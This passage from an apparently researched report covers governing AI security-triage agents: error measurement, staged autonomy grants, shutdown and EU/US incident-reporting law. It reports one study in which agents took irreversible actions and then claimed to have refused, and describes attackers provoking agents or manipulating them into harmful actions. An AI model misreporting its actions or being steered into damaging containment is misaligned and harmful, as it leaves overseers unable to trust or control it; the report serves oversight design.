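| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, second set | 5 | 30 | Labels in the CIC-IDS2017 dataset | 1 of 5 for GPT-4o-mini |

Small tests give only a rough estimate of how often a system misses attacks. A system that misses none of 50 attacks could still have a true miss rate of up to about 6%. The prototype in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* also caught every attack, but only four of its six test alerts were attacks, so its true miss rate could be above 50%.

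An overall rate can also hide the failures that matter most. The improved design of Tsegai and colleagues caught 217 of the 220 alerts about the two most common kinds of attack, but missed four of the other five, including one of the two alerts in which an intruder gained higher privileges. Its performance depended heavily on the model. On a smaller set of 54 attack alerts, it missed 7% with the open model Qwen3.5 9B and 91% with Llama 3.1 8B.

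Begimher and colleagues have the most attacks, but they generated their 794 cases from 129 incident patterns, so many cases resemble each other. They write that experienced analysts typically detect 85% to 90% of real attacks, which would make their agent better than people. That estimate comes from operational data, which probably omits attacks that everybody missed, so the true human rate may be lower.

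The share of an agent's closures that are wrong depends on how common attacks are among the alerts, as well as on the agent's error rates. In the test by Begimher and colleagues, 60% of the cases were attacks, and about 5.6% of the agent's closures were wrong. If only one alert in a thousand were real and the agent kept the same error rates, about one closure in 25,000 would be wrong. The mix of real and false alerts varies widely between SOCs. *CORTEX* (2025), a design for a team of triage agents, cites estimates that from 40% to almost 99% of alerts are false.

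### Agreement with past analysts

Many SOCs have no replayed attacks to test with, so they compare the agent's decisions with their analysts' past decisions. *REFINE* (2026), which presents a method for improving triage agents, uses such decisions as labels. It acknowledges that they reflect an organisation's priorities and tolerance for risk, and that analysts may legitimately disagree about the same alert.

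Agreement with analysts' past decisions is a seriously flawed standard for finding attacks they missed. Suppose 1,000 past alerts included 20 real attacks, of which the analysts caught 17. An agent that copied every decision would score 100% agreement while missing 15% of the attacks. An agent that judged every alert correctly would score only 99.7%, because the three attacks the analysts missed would count as its mistakes. Agreement is even less informative if the analysts saw an agent's verdicts before deciding, because some of them would have accepted its errors.

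Labels in research datasets can be wrong too, though usually for other reasons. Tsegai and colleagues counted an alert as harmless if it matched no annotated attack event. Three of their attack alerts came from log lines otherwise identical to harmless ones. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026), a study of computer memory analysis, recommends marking samples whose "benign" label conflicts with the technical evidence and leaving them out of training that requires confirmed harmless examples.

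Analysts' past decisions are still useful for finding cases to review. When the agent and the earlier analyst disagree, a second analyst who sees neither verdict can examine the original evidence. A sample of the cases where the agent and the earlier analyst agree needs the same review, because both may have missed the same attack.

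## How is authority to act set, tested and withdrawn?

Once a SOC knows roughly how often its agent is wrong, it has to decide what the agent may do without asking. Separate limits for each type of action are better than one setting for the whole agent, because an agent that searches logs well may still be dangerous if it can disable accounts.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems that help run IT services, treats autonomy as a matter of what a system is allowed to do, not how capable it is. An agent that diagnoses faults expertly cannot change a server if it has read-only access, while a crude program that cannot diagnose anything may be able to if somebody has approved one repair in advance.

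How much harm a mistake does also depends on the asset, the time and the data. Isolating an employee's laptop at noon is a nuisance, but isolating a customer-facing server halfway through a migration interrupts the business and may damage files. Sending a suspicious file to an outside laboratory is harmless if the file is a public brochure, but may break privacy law if it is a patient's record.

### Three schemes for granting authority

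Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix (2026), which he summarises for SANS, is a table with one row for each security workflow, such as removing phishing emails. It has five levels of autonomy:

- **Manual:** a person does all the work.
- **Advisory:** the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out.
- **Supervised:** the AI acts after a person approves each action.
- **Conditional:** the AI acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions.
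- **Independent:** the AI acts alone, and a person audits its actions afterwards.

The SOC sets a separate level for each of five classes of action: Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete. The phishing agent might read mailboxes at the Independent level but delete messages only at the Supervised level. Each row also lists the person responsible for the agent's actions and the date the permission expires.

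Isolating a computer counts as Write, because the agent can reconnect it with the same tool. Ending a process counts as Delete, because the process loses its working memory. These classes separate actions well but don't account for the asset affected, so isolating a spare laptop and isolating APP-07, the server in the migration case, are both Write. A SOC can give them separate rows, but only if it thinks to do so.

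Fatouros and colleagues use three approval tiers. Tier 1 covers triage, searches and other reversible work, none of which needs approval. Tier 2 covers reversible containment and medium-impact actions, which an analyst must countersign. Tier 3 covers actions that affect customers, are hard to reverse or have side effects. These need a recorded reason and approval from a named person.

The weakness is that the main agent chooses the tier, based on the action's type, severity and reversibility and the agent's own confidence. If the agent has no record that the customer portal runs on APP-07, it might classify isolating that server as reversible containment and choose Tier 2. Fatouros and colleagues plan to compare the agent's choices with the correct tiers in prepared scenarios but have not yet done so. Fixed software could instead look up the server's importance and choose the tier.

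SecODD, the proposal by Kang and colleagues that includes the migration case, borrows an idea from automated driving. A self-driving car has an operational design domain, the conditions in which it may drive itself, such as certain roads and weather. For a security agent, the domain is a set of permitted combinations:

ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

Here A is the set of asset classes, T the time windows, D the levels of data sensitivity and P the possible defensive responses. The product on the right contains every combination of the four, and the organisation permits some of them. Four asset classes, three time windows, three data levels and six responses give 216 combinations. A SOC might permit isolating an employee laptop with internal data during normal hours, but not isolating a customer-facing server with internal data during a migration window.

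In the example by Kang and colleagues, the agent may isolate machines outside production but needs two approvals to act on customer-facing services. It may never revoke credentials across the whole organisation. The domain can also include emergency exceptions, such as when there are severe signs of ransomware.

An agent is always in one of four control states:

| State | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
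| s₀, advisory | Propose actions for a person to approve |
| s₁, reversible automated | Take actions that people can roll back within a set time |
| s₂, high-impact automated | Take serious actions authorised in advance, which people must review afterwards |
| s₃, halt | Nothing, or only what its minimal remaining powers allow |

Alarms, overrides and failed update checks can move the agent from one state to another.

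The three schemes would treat the isolation of APP-07 differently. Under the Security Autonomy Matrix, the result depends on the level the SOC chose for Write actions in that workflow. Fatouros and colleagues would require a named person's approval if the agent recognised the effect on customers. Under SecODD, if the SOC had made current information about planned changes a condition for acting, the agent could only recommend the isolation. SecODD is the most precise of the three but requires the most upkeep, because every new server and maintenance window has to be in the right category.

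### Seven conditions and three measures

Kang and colleagues also propose seven conditions for judging whether an organisation took due care. They call these conditions a "Mitigation Safe Harbor" but do not claim that meeting them gives legal immunity.

1. The organisation keeps a versioned statement of the permitted domain and a list of forbidden actions.
2. People authorise high-impact actions in advance and review them within a time limit.
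3. Independent evaluators have attacked the agent in tests and studied its decisions while it had no power to act.
4. A tamper-evident log holds the inputs, software versions, scores, commands and overrides.
5. The organisation installs safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
6. Staff regularly rehearse rollback and overrides, using more than one channel.
7. The organisation reports incidents to the responsible registry at 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

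Evidence completeness is one of three measures that make some of these conditions easier to check. It is the share of required records available when an incident occurs. The default pass mark is 0.95, so an organisation with 19 of 20 required records would pass, even if the missing one was the log of the agent's commands.

Override latency is the time people take to override the agent. At least 95% of overrides must fall within the override window. If staff make 20 overrides in a quarter and one is far too slow, the SOC still passes, although the slow one may have been the only override at night.

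Recovery completion time runs from the start of a rollback until the system is back in a safe state. It excludes the time before anybody reports the mistake, which was the longer part of the outage in the migration case, so a SOC should also measure the whole outage.

### Auditing the mistaken isolation

Kang and colleagues applied four checks to the migration case.

| Check | Requirement | Result |
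|---|---|---|
| Permitted domain | The domain or an emergency exception covers the action | Fail: the domain did not include the migration window |
| Evidence | At least 95% of the required records are available | Pass |
| Override | At least 95% of overrides are in time, and high-impact actions have two approvals | Pass |
| Recovery | Staff have rehearsed the rollback or a safe fallback | Pass |

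These results are illustrative judgements about an invented case, not measurements from a SOC. Each operator can change the default pass marks.

The audit usefully distinguishes poorly set limits on the agent's authority from poor records or a faulty way of reversing its actions. It assigns most of the responsibility to the organisation, which had not given the agent information about planned changes. But the audit found this gap only after the agent had acted.

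The override check's result also depends on a debatable classification. Kang and colleagues treat the agent's response as reversible automation, but the agent froze a service account on a critical system, which is their own example of a high-impact action. If an auditor classified the response as high-impact, it would need two approvals, and without them the override check would fail.

The framework combines the findings in a score for how strongly an incident points to the organisation that deployed the agent:

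L = α × (outside the domain) + β × (1 − P) + γ × (a due-care condition violated)

The first and third brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. P is the probability of a timely override, and α, β and γ are weights chosen by policy. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a P of 0.94, the migration case would score 0.518, almost all of it from the first term. These weights are invented, and Kang and colleagues write that real ones need to be calibrated with data from working SOCs.

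### Limits on combinations of actions

An agent can do serious harm through actions that are each permitted. For example, if an agent may isolate any employee's laptop and a faulty detection rule flags all 600 of them, it can stop the whole office from working without exceeding its authority. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deciding how to deploy agents, therefore requires organisations to authorise concurrent actions, their sequence and their combined exposure, as well as single actions.

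A cap of ten isolations an hour would protect most of the office from the faulty rule. It would also stop the agent from isolating the eleventh laptop in a real outbreak, so reaching the cap should immediately alert a person who can raise it.

The order of actions also matters, because reading a confidential file and then contacting an outside website may be harmful even if each action is harmless alone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) compared two approval rules by replaying recordings of agents, some of which attackers had tried to manipulate in tests. A simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have required approval before 18 of 29 identifiable harmful actions. A rule that also considered what the agent had already read would have required approval before all 29. In harmless runs, it added only nine approval requests to the simple rule's 1,895.

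All 11 additional catches came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. The result shows that a sequence rule can help with little downside, but gives little indication of how often it would help in a SOC. The replay also could not show whether people would have refused the requests.

### Earning authority

An agent can start with no power to act. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), it starts in shadow mode, where software records its output but doesn't deliver it to anyone. In trial mode, people review every result. In production mode, the organisation's policy determines which results need review. The protocol records evidence for promotion, including the agent's error and override rates and whether its performance is stable across shifts.

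A SOC could run its agent in shadow mode on all alerts, then let it isolate laptops in one department during working hours, and later extend those hours. This resembles the staged release of a software update.

Shadow mode shows what the agent would have done, but can easily miss rare situations. If bulk migrations happen twice a year at random times, a 30-day trial has only about a 15% chance of including one. The SOC should therefore add simulated migrations and other unusual but legitimate work to the trial.

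*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends widening authority for one class of action at a time and warns against doing so on the basis of small samples. Thirty isolations without a mistake are still consistent with an error rate of almost 10%, and ruling out a rate above about 1% takes 300 such isolations. A SOC that isolates two production servers a month would need more than 12 years to reach 300, so for such actions it has to rely on simulations or keep requiring approval.

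The same guide warns of cases where people approve more of an agent's proposals unchanged but also have to roll back more of its actions. A manager who looked only at the approval rate might give the agent more authority when its reviewers had stopped reading the proposals.

An agent should not gain authority automatically when it performs well. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a design in which agents gain autonomy one skill at a time. Promotion requires evidence and a recorded human decision, but demotion is automatic when quality falls. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also separates evidence of an agent's competence from permission to act. Its profile for security operations has had only synthetic tests.

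### Expiry and suspension

Zeltser recommends that every grant of autonomy have an expiry date and a list of events that reopen the decision earlier. For the phishing agent, one such event might be removing two legitimate messages in a quarter. The expiry date forces someone to review even permissions that have caused no complaints. It should fall on a working day, because an agent whose grant lapses over a weekend may be unable to stop ransomware until someone renews it.

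The software must also enforce the expiry date. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that if a system checks permissions only when it starts, an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that is no longer valid. In Cloudflare's reference architecture, *The Agent Access Model*, an agent's credentials expire no later than the end of its task. If the agent loses a power because of a specified warning event, it can regain that power only in a newly authorised task.

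Kang and colleagues would suspend the agent's power to act if a rollback drill fails or takes too long, until the agent passes a new test. If the SOC allows 15 minutes to reconnect a server and the drill takes 22, the agent could only recommend isolations. People would have to carry them out, so the SOC needs enough staff to cover the suspension.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a design for network operations that reduces an agent's autonomy more selectively. If too many responses to one category of incident fail within a set period, the agent loses autonomy for that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can return to only giving advice. A SOC could use this approach to suspend automatic responses to ransomware while still letting the agent quarantine phishing emails.

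A change of model is a reason to reconsider an agent's authority to act, even if its permissions stay the same. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on tasks such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel. They told each model how accurate such predictions usually were, then let it act on its prediction or escalate to a person. GPT-5-nano tended to escalate unless the stated accuracy was above about 91%. For GPT-5-mini, from the same family, the threshold was about 53%.

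A SOC that switched from the first model to the second could therefore find its agent acting on many cases it used to escalate. The experiment involved no security alerts, and newer models may behave differently, but it gives a good reason to return an updated agent to shadow mode. Contracts should require vendors to disclose model changes, because a SOC can't retest an agent after a change it doesn't know about.

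### Shutting the agent down

The strongest form of suspension puts the agent in a safe state, where it is halted or has only minimal powers while essential services and defences keep running. Kang and colleagues want a qualified operator to have at least two independent ways of putting the agent in this state. They also require that the shutdown reduce the agent's powers without opening new routes for an attacker.

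The operator should be able to revoke the agent's credentials and block its commands in the tools themselves, because a message telling the agent to stop is not enough. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 leading models on recognising when not to act, and found cases of agents taking irreversible actions and then claiming to have refused.

The two shutdown channels must not share a point of failure. An operator might be able to stop the agent through its control panel or the organisation's login service, but both could fail if the agent had just revoked everyone's credentials. An emergency account outside the login service would still work. Staff should test it regularly and log every use, because it would also be useful to an attacker.

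Stopping the agent does not undo its earlier actions. The operator should cancel pending commands, list every computer and account the agent has contained, and have analysts review each one. Releasing them all automatically would restore access for any real attackers.

When an agent is shut down, analysts also have to take over its alerts. If the agent normally handles 500 alerts a day and each takes a person three minutes, the team has 25 more hours of work a day. A shutdown drill should therefore last long enough to show whether analysts can keep up and whether the detection tools still work without the agent.

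### When confidence scores and reversibility labels are wrong

Several of these schemes let an agent act alone if it is confident enough or if people can undo the action. Either judgement may be wrong. Chowdhury and Tanvir write that the confidence scores of detection systems are usually miscalibrated, meaning they don't match how often the verdicts are right. If the agent's score of 0.93 in the migration case was only four points too high, it should have been 0.89, which is below the 0.90 needed for isolation.

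DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated when they gave it no information about accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it was as much as 38 points too low or 27 points too high.

The researchers then trained one small model to apply a cost rule. Its decisions were nearly perfect when they gave it the likely accuracy of its prediction. Without that information, it made up estimates, and about 84% of its decisions were right. Teaching an agent to follow a threshold therefore seems much easier than giving it a reliable number to compare against it. A SOC can calculate that number for each kind of alert from its own verified cases, but rare kinds will have too few cases for a useful estimate.

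Reversibility labels are no safer. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use by how far people could undo their effects. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, their labels differed from labels derived from the tool makers' own hints. Sufi also reviewed 148 of the labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of his ratings matched the original labels, and in 67 cases he rated the effects as harder to undo. The review shows how much the labels depend on assumptions, but it does not show which labels were right because it was not an independent check.

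Their experiments also showed that the same undo method could work in one situation and fail in another. Restoring a saved copy of a file reversed the agent's edit but erased work a colleague had added later. Git, a program that tracks versions of files, has a documented way to undo a saved change, but this did not restore everything if the change was part of an unfinished merge.

A security label can be equally misleading. In an example from Fatouros and colleagues, holding a payment after a suspicious request for €184,000 counts as reversible. The bank can release the money later, but the client may already have missed a deadline. A SOC should test each label in rehearsals, including on a busy server that other people are changing.

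### Provoked responses

An attacker who knows how the agent responds to signs of an attack might imitate them to provoke it into isolating an important server or locking out the people who would respond to the intrusion. The agent would cause this damage while acting within its authority and following its rules.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) includes exposure to adversaries among its five criteria for granting autonomy. The others are consequence, reversibility, time pressure and how easily somebody can verify the decision. An action that is quick to undo may still be a poor candidate for autonomy if outsiders can trigger it at will.

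Requiring two signs of an attack helps only if a single harmless event is unlikely to trigger both. Suppose each of two ransomware indicators wrongly fires on 1% of harmless events. If they were independent, both would fire on 0.01%. But a bulk migration can cause mass renaming and heavy disk activity together. If both indicators fire together on 0.5% of harmless events, joint errors are 50 times as common as they would be if the indicators were independent. Ghanem proposes a similar ratio for measuring whether AI systems that write software and those that check it fail together.

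An attacker might produce both signs deliberately, so at least one should come from a source the attacker can't easily influence. The agent can also choose a response that is less useful to an attacker. For suspicious logins, Kang and colleagues suggest slowing repeated attempts or asking for further proof of identity instead of revoking everyone's credentials. These responses still inconvenience legitimate users but are much less likely to lock out the whole organisation.

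An intruder could exploit the limits on an agent by setting off enough false alarms to use up the hourly cap on isolations, or to make the SOC suspend automatic containment just before the real attack. Separate caps for laptops and critical servers would make the first tactic less effective. The SOC should counter the second by treating a sudden run of false alarms as a possible attack and assigning extra analysts before it reduces the agent's powers.

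## What do laws and official guidance require?

Under most schemes for granting authority, the SOC sets the agent's limits. The main EU and US rules require organisations to keep logs, report serious incidents quickly and protect people from certain automated decisions, but they rarely specify which actions a security agent may take on its own. Government agencies and researchers have published more specific, non-binding recommendations about agents.

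### Does the EU AI Act cover SOC tools?

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if its maker intends it for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, a closed list covering eight areas, such as critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment. Security operations is not one of the eight areas, so a triage agent is high-risk only if it also fits a listed use or meets the product criteria.

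Among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, critical infrastructure is the closest to security operations. This category covers safety components used to run digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. But Recital 55 excludes components intended only for cybersecurity. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law and impose no duties of their own.

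The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of tools that are not high-risk, including a decoy system that identifies and neutralises threats in real time. They also limit the high-risk category to tools used by organisations that a member state has formally identified as critical, so the same tool could be high-risk at a large water company but not at a smaller one.

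An ordinary triage agent is very probably outside the high-risk rules, even at a power company. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the draft, gives two examples from the electricity sector. Software that monitors the grid's computer networks for attacks is not high-risk, but software is high-risk if it looks for anomalies in data about grid stability or shutdown procedures.

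The word "solely" in the recital makes some cases difficult. A water company's agent might look for intruders and also stop a pump when the pressure seems dangerous. The exclusion would no longer apply, because stopping the pump is a safety function. Splitting the work between two linked agents would not restore the exclusion, because the Commission would assess them together. Adding a human approval step would not restore it either, because classification depends on the system's purpose.

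An agent that does only security work at a waterworks could still endanger people by mistakenly isolating a control computer and silencing a pressure alarm. The draft would apparently leave this agent outside the rules because its purpose is cybersecurity. For regulated products, however, the European Commission writes that a cybersecurity component can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. A security agent built into a medical device might therefore be high-risk when the waterworks agent is not.

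Some SOCs also use software that scores employees for signs of data theft. Annex III covers systems that monitor or evaluate workers' behaviour, and the draft mentions "employee risk profiling" as an example. The draft exempts systems that employers use only to protect property and company assets. A SOC that uses the scores to look for stolen files would probably qualify, but it would lose the exemption if the personnel department used the same scores in appraisals.

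The draft guidelines could still change, since the European Commission invited comments on them until 23 July 2026. The Commission also acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Logs and oversight under the AI Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products, as the trade association Leaseurope explains.

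According to McCann FitzGerald, Annex III systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A SOC might replace the language model inside an agent several times a year, and it is unsettled whether that counts as a significant change.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after its release and monitor its operation. The article lists what an entry must contain only for certain biometric systems. A provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) could arguably comply without recording which sources an agent failed to search.

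Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Being aware of automation bias may not help much, given how often analysts in Bono's phishing trial accepted a wrong verdict. A button that cancels a "ransomware" verdict and reconnects the server might also satisfy the article, even though it doesn't restore the sessions the customers lost.

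Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require both the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. If a security operations centre (SOC) rents its agent as a cloud service, the vendor may control most of the logs, so the SOC needs a contractual right to see them. If an analyst discovers after eight months that the agent wrongly closed an alert, the vendor and the SOC may both have lawfully deleted the record.

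Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to believe it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

### Duties that already apply

Other laws affect SOCs now, whether or not their tools are high-risk. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and most other financial firms. Its Article 9 mentions automatic isolation of affected systems as a technique firms may use, so EU law accepts automated containment of attacks. Firms must record all IT incidents and significant cyber threats. A supplementary regulation, 2024/1774, requires them to protect logs against tampering and deletion, detect logging failures and synchronise clocks. Each firm chooses its own retention period, based on the purpose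 of the logs and its risks.

DORA requires a firm to send its first notice of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. For example, a bank that becomes aware of an incident at 02:00 and classifies it as major at 10:00 has until 14:00. If a firm needs more than 24 hours to classify an incident, only the four-hour limit applies.

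The NIS2 Directive covers many medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services. Member states had to apply it through national laws from 18 October 2024, though many were late. Organisations must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month after that notice.

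Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 adds detailed rules for cloud providers, managed security providers and several other kinds of digital company. These companies must automate their monitoring where feasible and design it to minimise false positives and false negatives. They must also protect their logs from unauthorised changes and reassess events when new information becomes available. So if a security provider closed an alert in March and receives a matching indicator of attack in June, it should review the alert. The regulation doesn't set an acceptable error rate, and it lets companies decide how long to keep their logs.

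Under Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must keep a record of every breach, including those it does not report. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches. The rules described here predate any such amendment.

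The GDPR also limits how long organisations may keep personal data, though it sets no fixed period. A SOC that wants to keep decision records for two years has to show why it needs them for that long.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Companies must make this determination without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident.

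The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) binds shops and payment companies through contracts rather than legislation. It requires them to keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available for analysis. They must also use software that raises an alert if somebody changes existing log data.

| Duty | Design feature it affects | Who must comply | Retention period or deadline | Applies from |
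|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic event log | Providers of high-risk systems | Logging throughout the system's lifetime | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 in products |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Override and stop control | Providers of high-risk systems | None | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Log storage | Providers of high-risk systems | At least 6 months | Same dates |
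| AI Act, Article 26 | Trained overseers and log storage | Deployers of high-risk systems | At least 6 months for logs | Same dates |
| DORA incident reporting | Incident record and severity label | Financial firms | 4 hours from classification and 24 hours from awareness; update 72 hours after the first notice; final report a month after the update | 17 January 2025; detailed deadlines from March 2025 |
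| DORA logging rules | Tamper protection and synchronised clocks | Financial firms | Period set by the firm | 17 January 2025 |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Time of detection and assessment | Organisations under national NIS2 laws | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report a month after the 72-hour notice | 18 October 2024, subject to national law |
| Regulation 2024/2690 | Protected logs and reassessment of events | Cloud, managed security and other digital companies | Period set by the company | November 2024 |
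| GDPR, Article 22 | Human review of automated decisions | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | None | 25 May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Breach record | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | 72 hours | 25 May 2018 |
| SEC incident disclosure | Record of discovery and materiality assessment | US-listed companies | 4 business days from the materiality decision | 18 December 2023; 15 June 2024 for smaller companies |
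| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Log storage and change detection | Companies that handle card data, by contract | 12 months, with 3 immediately available | January 2025 as the only active version |

A single incident can trigger several of these duties. A listed bank whose customer data leaks may have to notify its financial supervisor, a data protection authority and its investors, and each deadline starts at a different point. The decision record should therefore show when the agent reached its verdict, when a person confirmed it, and when somebody judged how serious the incident was.

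### When the agent causes the incident

An organisation may have to report an incident even if there was no attacker. NIS2 and DORA define incidents broadly enough to include an unplanned outage that the organisation's own software caused. In the invented record of the migration case, the customer portal was failing for 44 minutes, from 02:21 to 03:05.

Under Regulation 2024/2690, an incident is significant if it makes a cloud service completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. If the portal was a cloud service and nobody could use it, the company would have to report the agent's mistake. The regulation excludes scheduled interruptions and the planned consequences of maintenance. But the company had planned the migration and not the isolation, so the exclusion probably would not apply.

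The GDPR may also apply, because losing access to personal data can be a breach. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, includes temporary loss of access in its guidelines on breaches. If an AI system wrongly isolates an online shop's server, the company might only need to record the breach internally. Isolating a server that holds a hospital's patient records could put people at risk, and the hospital would then have to notify its data protection authority.

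A security operations center that classifies wrongful containment only as a false positive could miss a reporting deadline. The agent's reversal procedure should therefore include checking how long the service was down and whose data was unavailable.

### Does an agent's verdict start the clock?

The NIS2 and GDPR deadlines, and one of DORA's, start when an organisation becomes "aware" of an incident. The EDPB considers an organisation aware when it has a reasonable degree of certainty that an incident has compromised personal data, and allows a short investigation first. The recitals of Regulation 2024/2690 use a similar test, applied after an initial assessment of the suspicious event. Neither settles whether an agent can make that assessment on the organisation's behalf, and no court seems to have decided the question.

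There is a good argument that an agent's initial assessment can start the organisation's deadlines, because the organisation chose the agent to make it and gave the agent power to act on the result. If only a human's knowledge counted, a company could postpone its deadlines by leaving the night shift unstaffed.

However, an agent's verdict may be far from reasonably certain. In the earlier example of a 99% accurate triage system, about ten in eleven alerts it labelled as attacks were harmless. An agent's decision to isolate a machine does not prove certainty either, because isolation that causes little disruption can be worthwhile even when an attack is unlikely.

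A verdict should probably count as awareness if similar verdicts have proved reliable. If 95 of a SOC's last 100 verdicts of the same kind were right, a regulator could reasonably treat the next one as knowledge of an incident. If only nine were right, the next one should start an investigation.

An agent can detect an incident days before an analyst confirms it. For example, an agent might correctly detect the theft of customer data at 02:14 on Saturday, and an analyst might confirm it at 09:00 on Monday.

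| Deadline | If the agent's verdict counts | If only the analyst's confirmation counts |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 early warning, 24 hours | Sunday, 02:14 | Tuesday, 09:00 |
| GDPR notice, 72 hours | Tuesday, 02:14 | Thursday, 09:00 |

If the early warning deadline runs from the agent's verdict, the organisation has missed it before the analyst arrives. If it does not, a regulator could still object that the organisation took more than two days to begin investigating. A cautious SOC would require a person to examine serious verdicts within a few hours and work to the earlier deadline when the evidence is strong. The first notice can be incomplete, because the GDPR allows organisations to provide information in phases. Reporting every flagged alert would be pointless, since most could be false alarms.

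DORA creates a further risk if the agent also assigns severity, because the supervisor may argue that the four-hour deadline starts when the agent labels an incident "major" as the regulation defines it. A firm can reduce the uncertainty by calling the agent's label provisional and naming the person who makes the formal classification, but that person still has to act promptly. The SEC's deadline depends less directly on the agent. The agent's alert may count as discovery of the incident, but the company still has to judge whether investors would consider it important.

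Outsourcing can also make it unclear when a customer became aware of a breach. The EDPB considers the customer aware once its service provider has informed it. If the provider's agent posts a verdict in a console at 02:14 and nobody at the customer reads it until morning, it is debatable whether the provider informed the customer at 02:14. The contract should specify which messages count as notice and who must receive them.

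If an agent wrongly closes an alert about a real attack, the organisation is not yet reasonably certain that an incident has occurred, so the reporting clock probably starts only when somebody discovers the mistake. Authorities may still ask why the organisation missed the attack. The GDPR separately requires appropriate security, and an organisation would find it hard to defend using an agent that routinely dismisses alerts when its searches find nothing.

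### Is locking out an employee a significant decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Disabling an employee's account may be such a decision, but freezing a service account that only programs use is not.

Under EU data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, whether a decision is significant depends on how strongly it affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes the person from something. A 15-minute lockout after a suspected password theft would very probably not be significant, but a two-week lockout that costs a contractor two weeks' pay might well be. A lockout that keeps an employee from working a Saturday shift and earning the overtime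 falls somewhere in between. There is no clear rule for when a lockout becomes significant.

The Commission's draft AI guidelines treat the permanent suspension of a worker's account on an online work platform as the end of the work relationship, and suggest that lengthy or frequent suspensions may have similar effects. The comparison with locking out an ordinary employee is rough, because the passage interprets the AI Act rather than the GDPR and the employee is usually still paid during a lockout. It still supports the view that duration and lost work matter more than whether the measure is called "temporary".

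The reason for the lockout also matters. An agent that disables an account because the employee downloaded unusual files is judging the employee, and its decision may lead to disciplinary action, whereas a lockout over a leaked password involves a judgement about the password. The AI Act's exemption for protecting company assets does not apply under the GDPR.

Human approval takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if the person has real influence over it. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, an agent's verdict might count as the decision if analysts approve nearly every lockout without examining the evidence. The case concerned credit, so the court's reasoning may not apply to security in the same way.

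If Article 22 applies, the employer needs an exception. Explicit consent is a weak basis because employees often cannot freely refuse. The employer could argue that the lockout is necessary to perform the employment contract, but would have to explain why a person could not have decided in time. Another exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The GDPR's Recital 71 mentions the security and reliability of a service as a possible reason for such a law. It is unsettled whether general duties to contain attacks, such as those in NIS2 laws, provide this authorisation.

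Employers can avoid much of the problem by keeping automatic lockouts short and having a person review them quickly. They should tell the employee the reason, unless this would help an attacker or spoil an investigation. They should also provide a way to challenge the decision without using the locked account, and record when the lockout began, who reviewed it and whether the employee lost any pay.

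### Official recommendations

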